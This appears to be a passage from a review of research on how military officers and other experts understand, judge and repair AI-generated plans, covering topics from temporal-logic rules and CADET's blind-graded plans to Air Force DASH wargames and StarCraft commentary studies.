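An invented repair shows why the sequence matters. Officers write a plan in which five Blue units attack the bridge and a sixth guards the fuel trucks, with orders to join the attack as soon as Red gives ground. In Red's rare victories, its company at the bridge withdraws, the guard joins the pursuit, and the Red reserve crosses the northern ford and destroys the trucks. Blue's vehicles run out of fuel before they can take the bridge.

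An officer who knows only that Blue lost its trucks might add a second guard with the same orders. Both guards would drive off when Red withdrew, and the plan would fail again. But an officer who understands how the loss happened would tell the original guard to stay whatever happens at the bridge. Red's trick depends on the guard leaving, so this repair stops it without extra troops.

### What a repaired plan can prove

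Even so, an officer told only that Blue lost its fuel might routinely order a permanent guard for the trucks, and so stop the raid without knowing about the false withdrawal. The repairs in the trial are therefore better evidence that the information was useful than that the experts understood the machine's strategy.

Harradon and colleagues do not give separate scores for finding a winning trace, following its sequence, explaining its success and repairing the plan. Separate scores would show where the process breaks down. If experts found and repaired nearly everything but explained little, the system would be good at exposing weak plans but poor at helping experts understand them. If they explained the strategies well but could not repair the plan, the problem might be the size of Blue's force rather than anyone's understanding.

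The paper also does not report how many experts took part. "Three of about five" counts groups of traces, so it could reflect one experienced planner's opinion or the agreement of ten. With results from several officers working separately, readers could see whether they reached the same explanation. Independent judgements are more valuable here because the developers reported on their own system. In some other studies, officers graded plans without knowing who had made them.

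The trial also did not compare the viewer with anything simpler. Experienced planners might have found the same weaknesses by watching an ordinary replay. A fuller experiment could give one group of officers the whole viewer, a second only the animated map and a third only the final result. All three would repair the same plan with the same forces and time. If the third group did as well as the first, the program and the timeline would have added little.

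Luck is another difficulty when wins are rare. Suppose Red wins 20 of 4,000 battles, or 0.5 per cent. Some of those wins may come from a good strategy and others from a run of lucky shots. Rare wins also make a repair hard to check. If the officers changed nothing and replayed the battle 100 times, the chance that Red would never win is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, so 100 replays without a Red win would be little evidence that a repair had worked.

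The better check is to make Red follow the winning strategy in every replay. If that strategy beats the old plan in 60 of 100 battles but the new plan in only 5, the repair works against it. Red should then train again against the repaired plan, because a real enemy could also adapt. Keeping a guard with the trucks at all times leaves one fewer unit at the bridge, and a retrained Red might exploit that instead.

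Despite these gaps, the experts had to use what they saw to make a better plan, and they did so for three strategies. This shows that people can learn something usable from machine-made traces of this kind, but not how often they would succeed or how much the readable program contributed to their success.

### Whether people understand readable rules

The case for neural program policies depends partly on the idea that people understand a machine better when its behaviour is written in meaningful terms. Researchers in *formal methods*, who describe systems in precise logical languages, have long assumed something similar. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested this assumption, first by reviewing the literature and then by running an experiment with people.

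They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret rules written in temporal logic, a language for statements about time. Three cited research on human understanding to support the claim. None had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

Signal temporal logic, the version that Siu and colleagues tested, has one symbol for "at every moment in this period" and another for "at some moment in this period". In a simple game, Blue might win by reaching a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of Red. A designer could give Blue two rules:

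- At some moment from step 0 to step 30, be at the goal.
- At every moment from step 0 to step 20, stay at least two squares away from Red.

Both sentences are easy to read, and many routes that obey them win. The rules are still unsafe because they also permit a losing route, in which Blue waits until step 21, walks right past a Red soldier and reaches the goal at step 30. A reader has to look for such a route to notice the problem, since even ten winning routes would not reveal it.

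Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults problems of this kind, set in a game of capture the flag. Each person judged 30 combinations of a starting map and a set of rules, saying whether the rules guaranteed a Blue win, allowed Blue to lose, or were impossible to satisfy. The rules appeared as formulas, as indented English text, or as a decision tree, which is a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions.

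On average, participants answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid rule sets and usually wrong about those that allowed Blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning route.

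Participants preferred English text to formulas but did no better with it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu told MIT News that the rules were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

People may find it easier to judge a single run. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied how students and researchers misread a related logic, partly by asking them whether one sequence of events obeyed a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. The comparison is rough because Greenman's participants had training in logic and only two answers to choose from. Still, an officer using Charles River's viewer also begins with a single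 run.

Siu and colleagues recommended showing people example runs next to the rules, much as the viewer does. The laboratory then tested a more demanding version of the idea. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, asked 55 adults to judge ten sets of rules each, and divided them into three conditions:

1. The first group had to draw example routes before answering. To call the rules valid, they drew three routes that obeyed them and won. To call them invalid, they drew one route that obeyed them and lost.
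2. The second group did the same, and software told them whether each route really obeyed the rules.
3. The control group simply answered.

The groups scored 66, 67 and 62 per cent, and the differences were not statistically significant. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The overall score of 65 per cent is not directly comparable with the 45 per cent in the earlier experiment, because participants now had two possible answers instead of three, and guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Drawing three winning routes also does little to reveal a losing one, which people tended to overlook.

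These results favour one part of the Charles River approach. People are poor at searching a set of rules for the exceptional case that defeats it, and the machine does that search for them. The officers start with a battle that Blue has lost and only have to work out what happened. The harder question returns after the repair, when somebody has to decide whether the new plan would hold against everything else Red might do. An officer who sees how the new plan stops the raid may be making the same mistake as the participants who found one winning route, so it would be safer to let the machine search again.

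### Remembering rules and using them to change a result

A separate experiment in *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the team behind *CoAX*, compared readable rules with another common form of explanation. In it, 340 people recruited online predicted how an AI system would sort wines or mushrooms into two types. Another 300 people failed a simple comprehension check and did not take part, so the results probably overstate how well the general public would do.

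Some participants saw a decision tree. In an earlier session with students, one student read the tree aloud to classify a wine. Its alcohol value was 13, above the threshold of 11, its "vinegar taint" was below 0.56, and its sulphates were 0.77, above 0.5, so the wine was Type 2. Other participants saw *weights*, numbers by which they could multiply each measurement before adding up the results. The type depended on whether the total was above or below zero. A third group saw a mixture of the two.

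When people could see the tree, they predicted the system's answer correctly for 78.7 per cent of mushrooms and 74.8 per cent of wines. Without it, their accuracy fell to 63.9 per cent for both, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They had to remember each threshold and which question came next, and one student in the earlier session compared a value with 0.56 when the correct number was 0.72. People who had learned from weights did about equally well whether or not they could see the weights.

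Neither weights nor rules worked better in every case. For wines, people who had to rely on memory scored 72.3 per cent after learning from weights and 63.9 per cent after learning from rules. For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation scored 78.7 per cent with rules and 65.6 per cent with weights. Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, because a wine's type depends on its measurements in a simpler, more additive way. Officers who study a program in the planning room and then work without it may likewise lose much of its benefit, especially if it has many branches.

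The experiment's second task comes closer to plan repair. Participants had to change one measurement so that the system would give the opposite answer. For wines, they succeeded in 43.6 per cent of attempts after learning from weights and 26.8 per cent after learning from rules. For mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference. In the researchers' computer model of the participants' reasoning, people with rules just repeated an earlier change in about 43 per cent of cases.

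The rules themselves caused some of the failures. The tree only approximated the AI system, giving the same answer for 90 per cent of the examples in the experiment. It was accurate enough to predict most answers but less useful for changing them, because the system did not necessarily switch from one type to the other at the threshold shown in the tree. A participant could move the alcohol value just past that threshold and see no change in the system's answer.

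A neural program policy avoids this problem wherever the experts wrote the threshold themselves, because the program that officers read is the one that runs. The problem remains at every ACT, where the network makes the choice. An analyst might conclude from the traces that Red raids the fuel trucks whenever fewer than two vehicles guard them. If officers then post exactly two guard vehicles, they are depending on an approximation where it is least reliable, and Red may raid the trucks anyway.

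## Officers judging machine-made plans

In an experiment older than the Charles River Analytics trial, officers graded plans without knowing whether people or a computer had written them. They did not have to repair a plan, as the experts in that trial did. The computer's plans came from CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which expanded a commander's rough course of action into a detailed battle plan. Carnegie Group, a US company, began developing CADET in 1996, according to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016).

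### From a sketch to five hundred tasks

A US Army commander typically sketches at least three courses of action (COAs) on a map, each with a short written statement. Three or four staff officers then spend two to eight hours working out the tasks, routes, timings, supplies and losses. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how the CADET software did this work in about 20 seconds on a mid-level laptop. The planner entered between 2 and 20 high-level tasks, and CADET broke these into as many as 500 smaller ones.

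CADET did not learn by trial and error. It applied rules that experts had written, in repeated rounds:

1. It picked the task with the highest priority or the least freedom in its timing.
2. It expanded that task into smaller ones, and stopped for scheduling after about 10 to 20 new tasks.
3. It narrowed the possible start and end times to fit the constraints. One constraint might be that a unit must start to seize a hill between 30 minutes and two hours before another starts to secure it.
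4. It assigned units and times, and estimated routes, supplies and losses.

Some rules added the enemy's reactions to the plan. When one brigade passes through another's lines to attack, both are exposed to artillery. CADET therefore looked for enemy guns within range and, if it found any, added an enemy barrage. The barrage triggered a second rule, which added tasks for friendly units to locate the guns and fire back. The chain always stopped after an action, a reaction and a counteraction. Experts advised that anything further ahead was too uncertain to plan in detail.

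CADET estimated losses with a formula based on the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy. For an attacking unit it was

attacker's losses = K × a × (t × d × D / A)^0.41

where A and D are the strengths of attacker and defender, a and d are factors for their postures, t is a factor for the terrain, and K sets the scale. Doubling the defender's strength multiplies the attacker's losses by 2^0.41, or about 1.33. An officer who read the finished plan would see a battalion's weapons fall from 92 to 78 per cent of full strength, but not the assumption that produced the drop.

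Kott and colleagues wanted users to be able to follow how CADET planned. They chose a simple scheduling method partly because users found its results easier to understand, and they rejected an existing planner partly because it worked out counteractions in ways that users might not be able to see. Users could also watch the plan grow about ten tasks at a time. Most did so only a few times, then let CADET run to the end once they felt confident in its conclusions, though nobody tested whether that confidence was justified.

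### The synchronization matrix

The staff normally records its work in a *synchronization matrix*, a table with time running across the top. Each row covers either a part of the force or a function such as manoeuvre, intelligence or supply. A small matrix for the bridge battle might look like this:

| | Minutes 0–15 | Minutes 15–30 | Minutes 30–45 | Minutes 45–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected enemy action | Shells the northern ford | Reserve drives north | One company defends the bridge | Reserve turns back |
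| Intelligence | Blue 5 looks for the reserve | Blue 5 follows the reserve | Blue 5 follows the reserve | Blue 5 reports its return |
| Supporting effort | Blue 2 approaches the ford, then withdraws | Blue 2 waits behind the wood | Blue 2 waits behind the wood | Blue 2 blocks the road from the north |
| Main effort | Blue 1 and Blue 3 stay under cover | Blue 1 and Blue 3 move up | Blue 1 fires on the bridge's defenders | Blue 3 crosses |

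Each row of the matrix gives the order of one part's tasks. Each column shows what has to happen at the same time, which is very hard to see in a COA trace of 4,320 separate orders. The matrix does not show which cells depend on which. For example, Blue 3 should cross only if the reserve has gone north, but an officer has to guess this from the order of the columns.

People who write a matrix by hand sometimes add a few words about purpose. In one handmade example that Kott and colleagues reproduce, the left brigade falls back to draw the enemy's first wave forward, while a reserve unit prepares to reinforce the right "to show strength in East". A reader can recognise this as a trap. Their short extract from a CADET plan mostly lists tasks, such as a march, a passage of lines and a barrage, without stating their purpose. COA-GPT, a later planner built on a language model, can describe its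 strategy in sentences.

CADET's users had some difficulty understanding its synchronization matrices, even though they used the format every day. Kott and colleagues suggest that such a matrix works as shorthand for its writers' own thinking, so a reader who was not there when it was written does not know the arguments behind each cell. CADET's matrices were also unusually large, and users got lost in them. Planners may therefore fail to understand a machine's plan even when it is in a familiar format and the program follows rules supplied by military experts.

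### Grading plans without knowing who made them

Kott and colleagues compared CADET with human staffs in an experiment that resembled the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In this experiment, the judges only had to grade the plans, not guess who had made them.

The researchers took five scenarios from recent US Army exercises, all brigade attacks. For each, they had the commander's sketch and the matrix the staff had written by hand. They gave the same sketches to CADET without adapting its rules to the scenarios. A retired Army officer then changed or deleted at most 2 to 3 per cent of the entries in each CADET matrix, as a real user might.

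The researchers hid who had made each plan by putting all the plans into the same spreadsheet format and producing two versions of each. They corrected the spelling and standardised the abbreviations in one copy of every human plan so that it looked machine-made. To make one copy of every CADET plan look human, they added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms, without changing the content of any plan. This made 20 packages, each with a sketch, a statement, a matrix and a questionnaire.

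Nine officers of the Army and Marines served as judges. Most were colonels or lieutenant colonels on active duty, and two had recently retired. Each received four packages at random, never two from the same scenario, and gave every plan three grades:

- correctness and feasibility, from 1 to 10
- completeness and thoroughness, from 1 to 10
- quality compared with the plans they saw in the Army at the time, from "much worse" to "much better"

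The instructions defined a grade of 5 as typical quality at the time. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2, and the difference was not statistically significant. These averages combine the grades, so they cannot show whether CADET's plans were, for instance, more thorough but less correct.

Kott and colleagues also give averages for the two undisguised sets. The other two figures in this table are approximations derived from the overall averages.

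| Who made the plan | Original style | Disguised style |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.9 | 5.0 (looks machine-made) |
| CADET and one officer | 4.4 | 4.0 (looks human-made) |

Both groups of plans scored higher when they looked machine-made. For the human plans, correcting the spelling and tidying the terms apparently mattered more than who had done the planning. This may be chance, since nine judges rated four packages each, for only 36 evaluations, or about nine per set. The result still matters for studies that ask experts to rate explanations, because neat presentation could raise the scores without adding content.

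The small sample also makes the main result less certain. With 18 evaluations on each side and a standard deviation of 2, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.3 points. CADET's true average could be anywhere from about 1.5 points below the human staffs' to about 1.1 above it. The experiment shows that CADET's plans were not dramatically worse, but it does not show that they were equally good.

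The time saved was much larger than any such uncertainty. CADET needed less than two minutes per plan and the retired officer about 20, or roughly 0.4 person-hours in total. People familiar with the exercises estimated that four or five officers had worked for three to four hours on each human plan, or about 16 person-hours. The CADET plans therefore took about one-fortieth as many person-hours, though this leaves out the time spent entering the sketch into the computer.

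Before the experiment, some planners worried that a computer's plans would be simplistic and easy for an enemy to predict. The grades could not settle this, because no judge played the enemy. A later experiment at Fort Leavenworth gave slightly better evidence. Two teams of eight officers, whose members had 11 to 23 years of service, completed a brigade's full planning cycle, one by hand and the other with CADET and related tools. The team with the tools finished much faster with plans of similar quality, and the observers saw no sign of by-the-book planning. However, with only one team using each method, a difference between the teams could easily have hidden a difference between the methods.

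### A good grade for the wrong reasons

CADET's plans impressed the judges because they looked sophisticated and seemed to counter enemy moves well in advance. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, call this apparent foresight "largely an illusion". The human commander supplied the strategy in a sketch, and CADET filled in the details. It did this by working backwards from the sketch's key events and adding whatever reactions its rules listed, and it never looked ahead.

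A judge could therefore grade a plan fairly and still be quite wrong about how CADET produced it. The plan may well be good, since the friendly guns are ready before the enemy opens fire. But an officer who credits CADET with foresight would also expect its plans to allow for an enemy who moves his guns after the first exchange or places a decoy battery to draw fire. The plans would allow for neither, because CADET's chain stops at the counteraction and it does not reason about deception.

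Some judges also gave low grades partly because they misunderstood where the plans came from. They strongly disliked the long, detailed matrices, and their comments suggested that they pictured staff officers wasting hours on needless detail, though the detail had taken nobody any time.

With little extra effort, the researchers could have tested understanding by asking each judge how the plan would change if the enemy artillery were moved out of range. The correct answer is that the barrage, the search for the guns and the return fire would all disappear. An officer could fail this task prediction test after giving the plan a 9, so a high grade does not show understanding. A low grade does not show a lack of it either, since an officer may see exactly why a plan takes a risk and still refuse to take it.

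### Explaining recommendations to vehicle operators

CADET's judges saw no explanations, so their grades cannot show what an explanation would have added. Researchers who study operators of unmanned vehicles have tested this by giving people the same kind of recommendation with more or less explanation. Many of them use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. It divides what a system can tell its operator into three levels. At the bridge, they might look like this:

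- Level 1 covers the system's goals and proposed actions: "Send Blue 2 to the ford and Blue 3 to the bridge."
- Level 2 adds its reasoning: "Red's reserve is likely to follow Blue 2."
- Level 3 adds the expected outcome and its uncertainty: "Blue will probably take the bridge, but fog would make this less certain."

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested these levels with people who played the operator of several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Every participant completed eight missions in each of three conditions, seeing only level 1 in the first, levels 1 and 2 in the second, and all three levels in the third. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

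The agent's errors let researchers score two abilities separately. *Correct acceptance* means following the agent when it is right, and *correct rejection* means overruling it when it is wrong. An operator who always accepts the first plan would never make a correct rejection, but would still choose correctly in five out of eight missions. A single accuracy score of 62.5 per cent would make that operator look moderately competent.

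With more explanation, participants were better at using the agent's good advice and rejecting its bad advice. They also found the agent easier to use and trusted it more, and their better rejection of bad advice shows that this trust was not simply greater acceptance of everything it suggested. Their workload and response times did not increase, although earlier studies had found that extra transparency required more time and effort from operators.

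Later work supports part of this result. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Participants relied on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability, whereas trust that came from transparency led to more correct rejections. A long record of good plans may therefore lead people to trust a planning tool without checking its plans, much as CADET's users stopped stepping through the plans it produced.

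Operators may sometimes need to know a system's limits more than the reasons for its choices. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* summarises a study by Talone in which people trained with an object-detecting robot that was less reliable around certain materials. Participants who had learned in detail how the robot performed in different conditions tended to rely on it more appropriately, agreeing with it more often where none of those materials were present. This knowledge helped them judge when the robot was likely to be right, although it did not explain why the robot made a particular choice.

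These tasks are much simpler than judging a COA. An operator in Mercado's experiment could find the conflict by comparing the agent's reasons with a message about the commander's intent, and the researchers knew which plan was correct. A brigade's plan has hundreds of connected tasks, and there is no known correct plan to compare it with. In *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), from the same Army laboratory, wrote that existing methods for joint decisions by people and AI worked only for simple decisions and offered "very limited" transparency for complex ones. They suggested that a range of nearly optimal solutions might help a commander more than a single best one, and that researchers still had to work out how this related to transparency.

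### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has since built tools that offer such a range. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams quickly write planning tools, and *battle managers*, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, test them in simulated battles. After the first experiment, in the summer of 2025, the Air Force said that AI had made planning seven times as fast with no more mistakes than people made.

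In the second, in July 2025, battle managers had to decide which weapons or aircraft to use against a target and sometimes which supporting forces to send. According to a general cited in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. He added that not all of the machine's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather, and an officer needs more expertise to notice such a mistake than an absurd one.

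DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were viable and valid, and the Air Force said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a set of 300 options for one problem would include about 90 bad ones. The tools ranked their options, so nobody had to read all 300, but a ranking helps only if the bad options are near the bottom.

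The tools often gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident. Confidence alone is weak evidence that the reasons helped, as Hong and Roth's experiment with GPT-4 showed. The Air Force could have tested this by showing some battle managers the reasons and others only the rankings, then counting how many of the bad recommendations each group rejected, but it has reported no such comparison.

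One battle manager described something close to an insight. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. The exercise made him consider whether a satellite could do the job without endangering a crew. He also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The list of options had changed what he considered, though he might not yet know when a satellite was a good choice. Several colleagues also said that the exercise had made them more aware of forces outside the Air Force, so the wider scenario may deserve as much credit as the software.

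The third experiment covered complete courses of action (COAs), such as how to get a bomber to its target with refuelling, reconnaissance and cyber support. Six companies and an Air Force team built the tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel used them. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that the tools generated COAs in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tools' COAs were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their COAs were viable and tactically valid.

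These numbers favour the machines more than a fair comparison might. They compare the best tools with typical human performance, and the average tool may have done much worse. Henley does not identify the people who judged the COAs, how many they judged or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. CADET's evaluation was small, but it reported the judges' ranks, the grading scale and how the plans were disguised. "Viable" is also a modest standard. A bomber's route can be flyable, within fuel limits and tactically sound, and still be a poor choice compared with another.

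Weather also limits how far the 97 per cent can be generalised. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that some recommendations in the earlier experiments were wrong because the Air Force had not given the tools any weather data. A person would have taken the weather into account without being told to. The simulation in the third experiment still could not represent weather fully, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. Talone's result suggests that a plain warning ("this tool does not know the weather") might protect battle managers better than a paragraph of reasons for each recommendation.

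Participants in the third experiment said that their trust in the tools grew. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said that she was sceptical at first, but that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" which gave her crew a good starting point. She seems to have trusted the tools to produce drafts, which is a sensible use of plans that are mostly right. The Air Force has not published a measure of whether she or anyone else understood why a tool rated one course of action above another.

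In 2026 the experiments became more ambitious, but the published results still concern speed and workload. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a May event that linked three tools in a chain. The first identified objects, the second matched forces to them, and the third generated COAs. One captain said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one. A chain makes explanation harder because a poor COA may result from an object the first tool misidentified, and the third tool's explanation would not reveal this.

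Another DASH followed in July 2026, with tools that recommended actions against targets and generated COAs. Researchers collected data on how people worked, and right after each run, software showed crews and developers how the tools had affected the process. Henley's U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* reports that the researchers concluded a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. The article contains no figures on viability and no test of explanations. An operator with a lighter workload may use the spare attention to check the machine's plans, or may check them less because the work has become easy.

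The Air Force now wants to use such tools on both sides of its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, saying that the tools for exploring friendly courses of action "apply equally well on the 'red' side". He also said that adversaries may think and use technology differently. An expert on the adversary would therefore have to judge whether a Red plan is believable as well as viable, because a tool could produce viable plans that no Red commander would choose.

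### A NATO wargame and model-written texts

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway has tested whether language models can both run a wargame and take part in it. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, an experiment held on November 28, 2025. In the first of three phases, AI played a complete game alone. It produced a coherent story but made critical errors in following the game's procedures. In the second, people played with AI, which taught them the rules well but applied them less accurately. For the third, the staff gave the AI the rules in a more structured format, and both its compliance and its rulings improved markedly.

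The first phase illustrates the difference between a plausible account and a faithful one. A sentence like "Blue 3 seizes the bridge at dusk" sounds just as plausible whether or not Blue 3 had any moves left. An officer who reads only the story could draw a lesson from a battle the rules did not allow. Better formatting reduced the problem, which suggests some of the failures came from how the staff had presented the rules.

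The experiment assessed only explanations of the rules. A player can learn from an AI how far a unit may move and still not know why the AI sent it north. The centre described its findings in words but did not publish scores or the number of players, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was.

In *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming*, Meerveld and colleagues (2026) had wargaming experts directly compare texts by people and language models for several tasks in preparing and running a wargame. Wherever a comparison was possible, the machine-written texts matched or surpassed the human ones. Meerveld and colleagues deliberately did not examine how well language models make decisions in a game, a task at which earlier studies had found them worse than people.

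The experts judged how useful the texts were, which is the right measure for a staff short of wargame designers. Their verdict does not apply to explanations of strategy. An expert can check a scenario description by reading it, because the text is the product. But an explanation of why Blue 2 turned back can be just as well written and still misrepresent how the policy chose that move.

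## How StarCraft experts follow a game, and reviews built to help them

Charles River Analytics adapted the strategy game StarCraft II for its trial. At the game's tournaments, professional commentators called shoutcasters describe fast battles between two armies. Their audience cannot ask them questions, so they have to guess what viewers need to hear. Researchers in Oregon studied shoutcasters for clues to what an AI's explanations should contain.

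### Which questions commentators answer

For *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) randomly chose one game from each of ten professional matches from 2016 and 2017. Sixteen commentators appeared in the recordings, working in pairs. The researchers set aside jokes and small talk, then sorted the remaining 1,024 explanations by the question each one answered. The examples in this table are invented and use the battle for the bridge.

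| Question | Count | Share of explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | 595 | 58% | "Blue 2 is pulling back." |
| What could happen? | 376 | 37% | "If the reserve goes north, the bridge is exposed." |
| How should one play? | 233 | 23% | "Always keep a reserve near the bridge." |
| How good was that action? | 112 | 11% | "A well-timed withdrawal by Blue 2." |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 | 3% | "Blue 2 turned back because of the shelling." |
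| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 | 1% | "Blue 3 hasn't crossed because Red still holds the bridge." |

Some explanations answered more than one question, so the counts add up to more than 1,024.

The researchers were surprised that "why" came up so rarely. In an earlier study of software that reacts to its user's surroundings, "why" was the explanation participants wanted most, and about 19 per cent asked for it.

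One possible reason is that a "why" explanation links two moments in time. For example, a commentator explained that a player who had just seen the enemy's first flying units would now invest in air defences. To say this, the commentator had to remember the sighting, predict the purchase and connect the two while the game carried on. Commentators often interrupted themselves and each other when something new happened, so they had little time to make such links.

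Dodge and colleagues also suggest a competing interpretation, that the audience didn't need many "why" explanations. People tend to ask why when something surprises them. Viewers who sought out these recordings probably knew the game well and expected most of what the professionals did. We can't tell from the recordings which interpretation is right, because nobody asked the viewers what they wanted to know.

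Commentators may leave out explanations of why a player acted because they lack time or because nothing surprises the audience. Both reasons suggest that a planning staff needs more of these explanations than a StarCraft audience gets. An analyst can pause a COA trace to make time for them, and an unfamiliar machine-made plan will surprise the officers who study it.

Commentators could quickly suggest why a player had made a decision by stating a general rule. One said that when four enemy units are across the map, a player needs more fighters and can therefore make fewer workers. Viewers could infer why this player had stopped making workers, though nobody had traced the decision back to earlier events. That inference is usually safe with a human professional, but an AI may have stopped for some other reason, which would make the rule a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

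The commentators talked about the order of events in 26 per cent of what they said and the timing of events in 24 per cent, averaged over the ten pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 9 to 55 per cent for order and from 12 to 41 per cent for timing. Even a brief remark about time can reveal a strategy. For example, when a commentator says that a player has built a third base unusually early, informed viewers understand that the player is investing in income at the expense of soldiers.

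Commentators usually gave exact counts of workers, since losing five matters and the screen shows the total, but about half of their remarks on cheap soldiers gave no precise number, as in "a lot of marines". An account of the bridge battle could likewise give the exact number of fuel trucks but describe the force that went north as "most of the reserve".

### What commentators watch

The commentators almost always had a panel open that showed what each player was building. They often switched to a list of each side's units when a fight was about to start, and signs of combat prompted 30 of the 51 switches. They checked totals of past losses or income only 13 times, 10 of them shortly after a fight had ended.

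Commentators normally see both armies, but they can limit the view to what one player sees. They did this 36 times, 29 of them to judge a player's scouting. A trace of the bridge battle should therefore record what each unit could see when it received an order, because a move that looks foolish to someone who sees everything may have been sensible given what the unit could see.

Dodge and colleagues point out that many explanation systems prioritize performance measures, whereas commentators mostly watched actions in progress. Their study describes what skilled explainers do, but it did not test whether the commentary helped the audience understand the game better. Even these experts missed things, as when one pair had the camera on a fight and noticed only afterwards that a player had lost a whole base elsewhere.

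### How experienced players search a replay

In a companion study, *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017), the same group asked ten pairs of students to work out the players' strategies for themselves from a 16-minute replay. The students had on average about 140 hours of experience with the game, and none studied computer science. The researchers told them that one of the players was an AI with some flaws, but both were human professionals, because the researchers could not find an AI that played well enough. The pairs could pause, rewind and move around the map, and they wrote down every event they considered critical to the outcome.

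Of the 202 questions participants asked aloud, 148 were about what was happening or had happened, and 21 were about why a player did or didn't do something. Two pairs asked 140 of the questions, so these proportions mostly reflect four people. In many of the "what" questions, participants wanted more than a running commentary, such as what a player was currently building, when something had started, or what a group of units in one part of the map was doing.

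About half of the "why" questions followed a surprise. One participant saw a large group of units sitting in a corner and asked why the player hadn't sent them to fight. Two pairs asked no "why" questions and remarked that the player was doing the standard things. This fits the idea that informed viewers rarely need to ask why as long as a player behaves as they expect. It also limits how far the findings apply to real AI players, since a program with unfamiliar methods would probably have prompted more "why" questions.

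Participants seldom needed more than a few clicks to answer a question, but they had many places to look, and the contents kept changing. The researchers asked about a sample of the participants' moves around the replay. Participants had made 46 per cent of these moves to monitor the situation, 26 per cent to look at something new, and 21 per cent to update information that might be out of date.

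Searching took a lot of time. The pairs spent 34 minutes on average on the 16-minute replay, and the slowest took 61. One pair moved around the map seven times to find out what a player was building, although a menu would have shown it in two clicks. Three pairs rarely rewound the replay, so they finished sooner but had to ignore many events.

Missed events were a more serious problem. The players built eight new bases during the game, and most participants considered a new base critical because it provides resources for a larger army. Eight of the ten pairs noted at least three of the new bases, but only one pair noted all eight. Penney and colleagues traced nine of the misses to distractions, eight of which were units that were fighting or might be about to fight. Some pairs missed a new base 90 seconds into the game, when there were only 13 objects to keep track of. Once the fighting began,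 participants rarely noted scouting, though both players continued to scout.

An officer watching the bridge battle could make the same mistake. If shells are still falling near the northern ford at minute 19, the officer may watch them and miss the Red reserve leaving the bridge. A plain replay contains every event but doesn't help the officer choose which ones to watch.

### Letting a program choose the moments

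A program can do some of this choosing. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) describes an algorithm that makes a short video of an AI agent's most important moments. A moment counts as important if the agent's choice makes a large difference to the result.

The algorithm uses Q(s, a), the total reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then goes back to following its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and its worst action:

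I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If Blue's policy earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no discount for time, then Q is its estimate of Blue's chance of winning. With these rewards, two states from the bridge battle might compare as follows.

| | 08:00, Blue 2 drives north on an empty road | 12:05, shells land near Blue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Keep driving: 0.80 | Pull back: 0.80 |
| Another action | Turn aside: 0.79 | Halt: 0.55 |
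| Worst action | Halt: 0.79 | Drive on: 0.45 |
| Importance | 0.80 − 0.79 = 0.01 | 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 |

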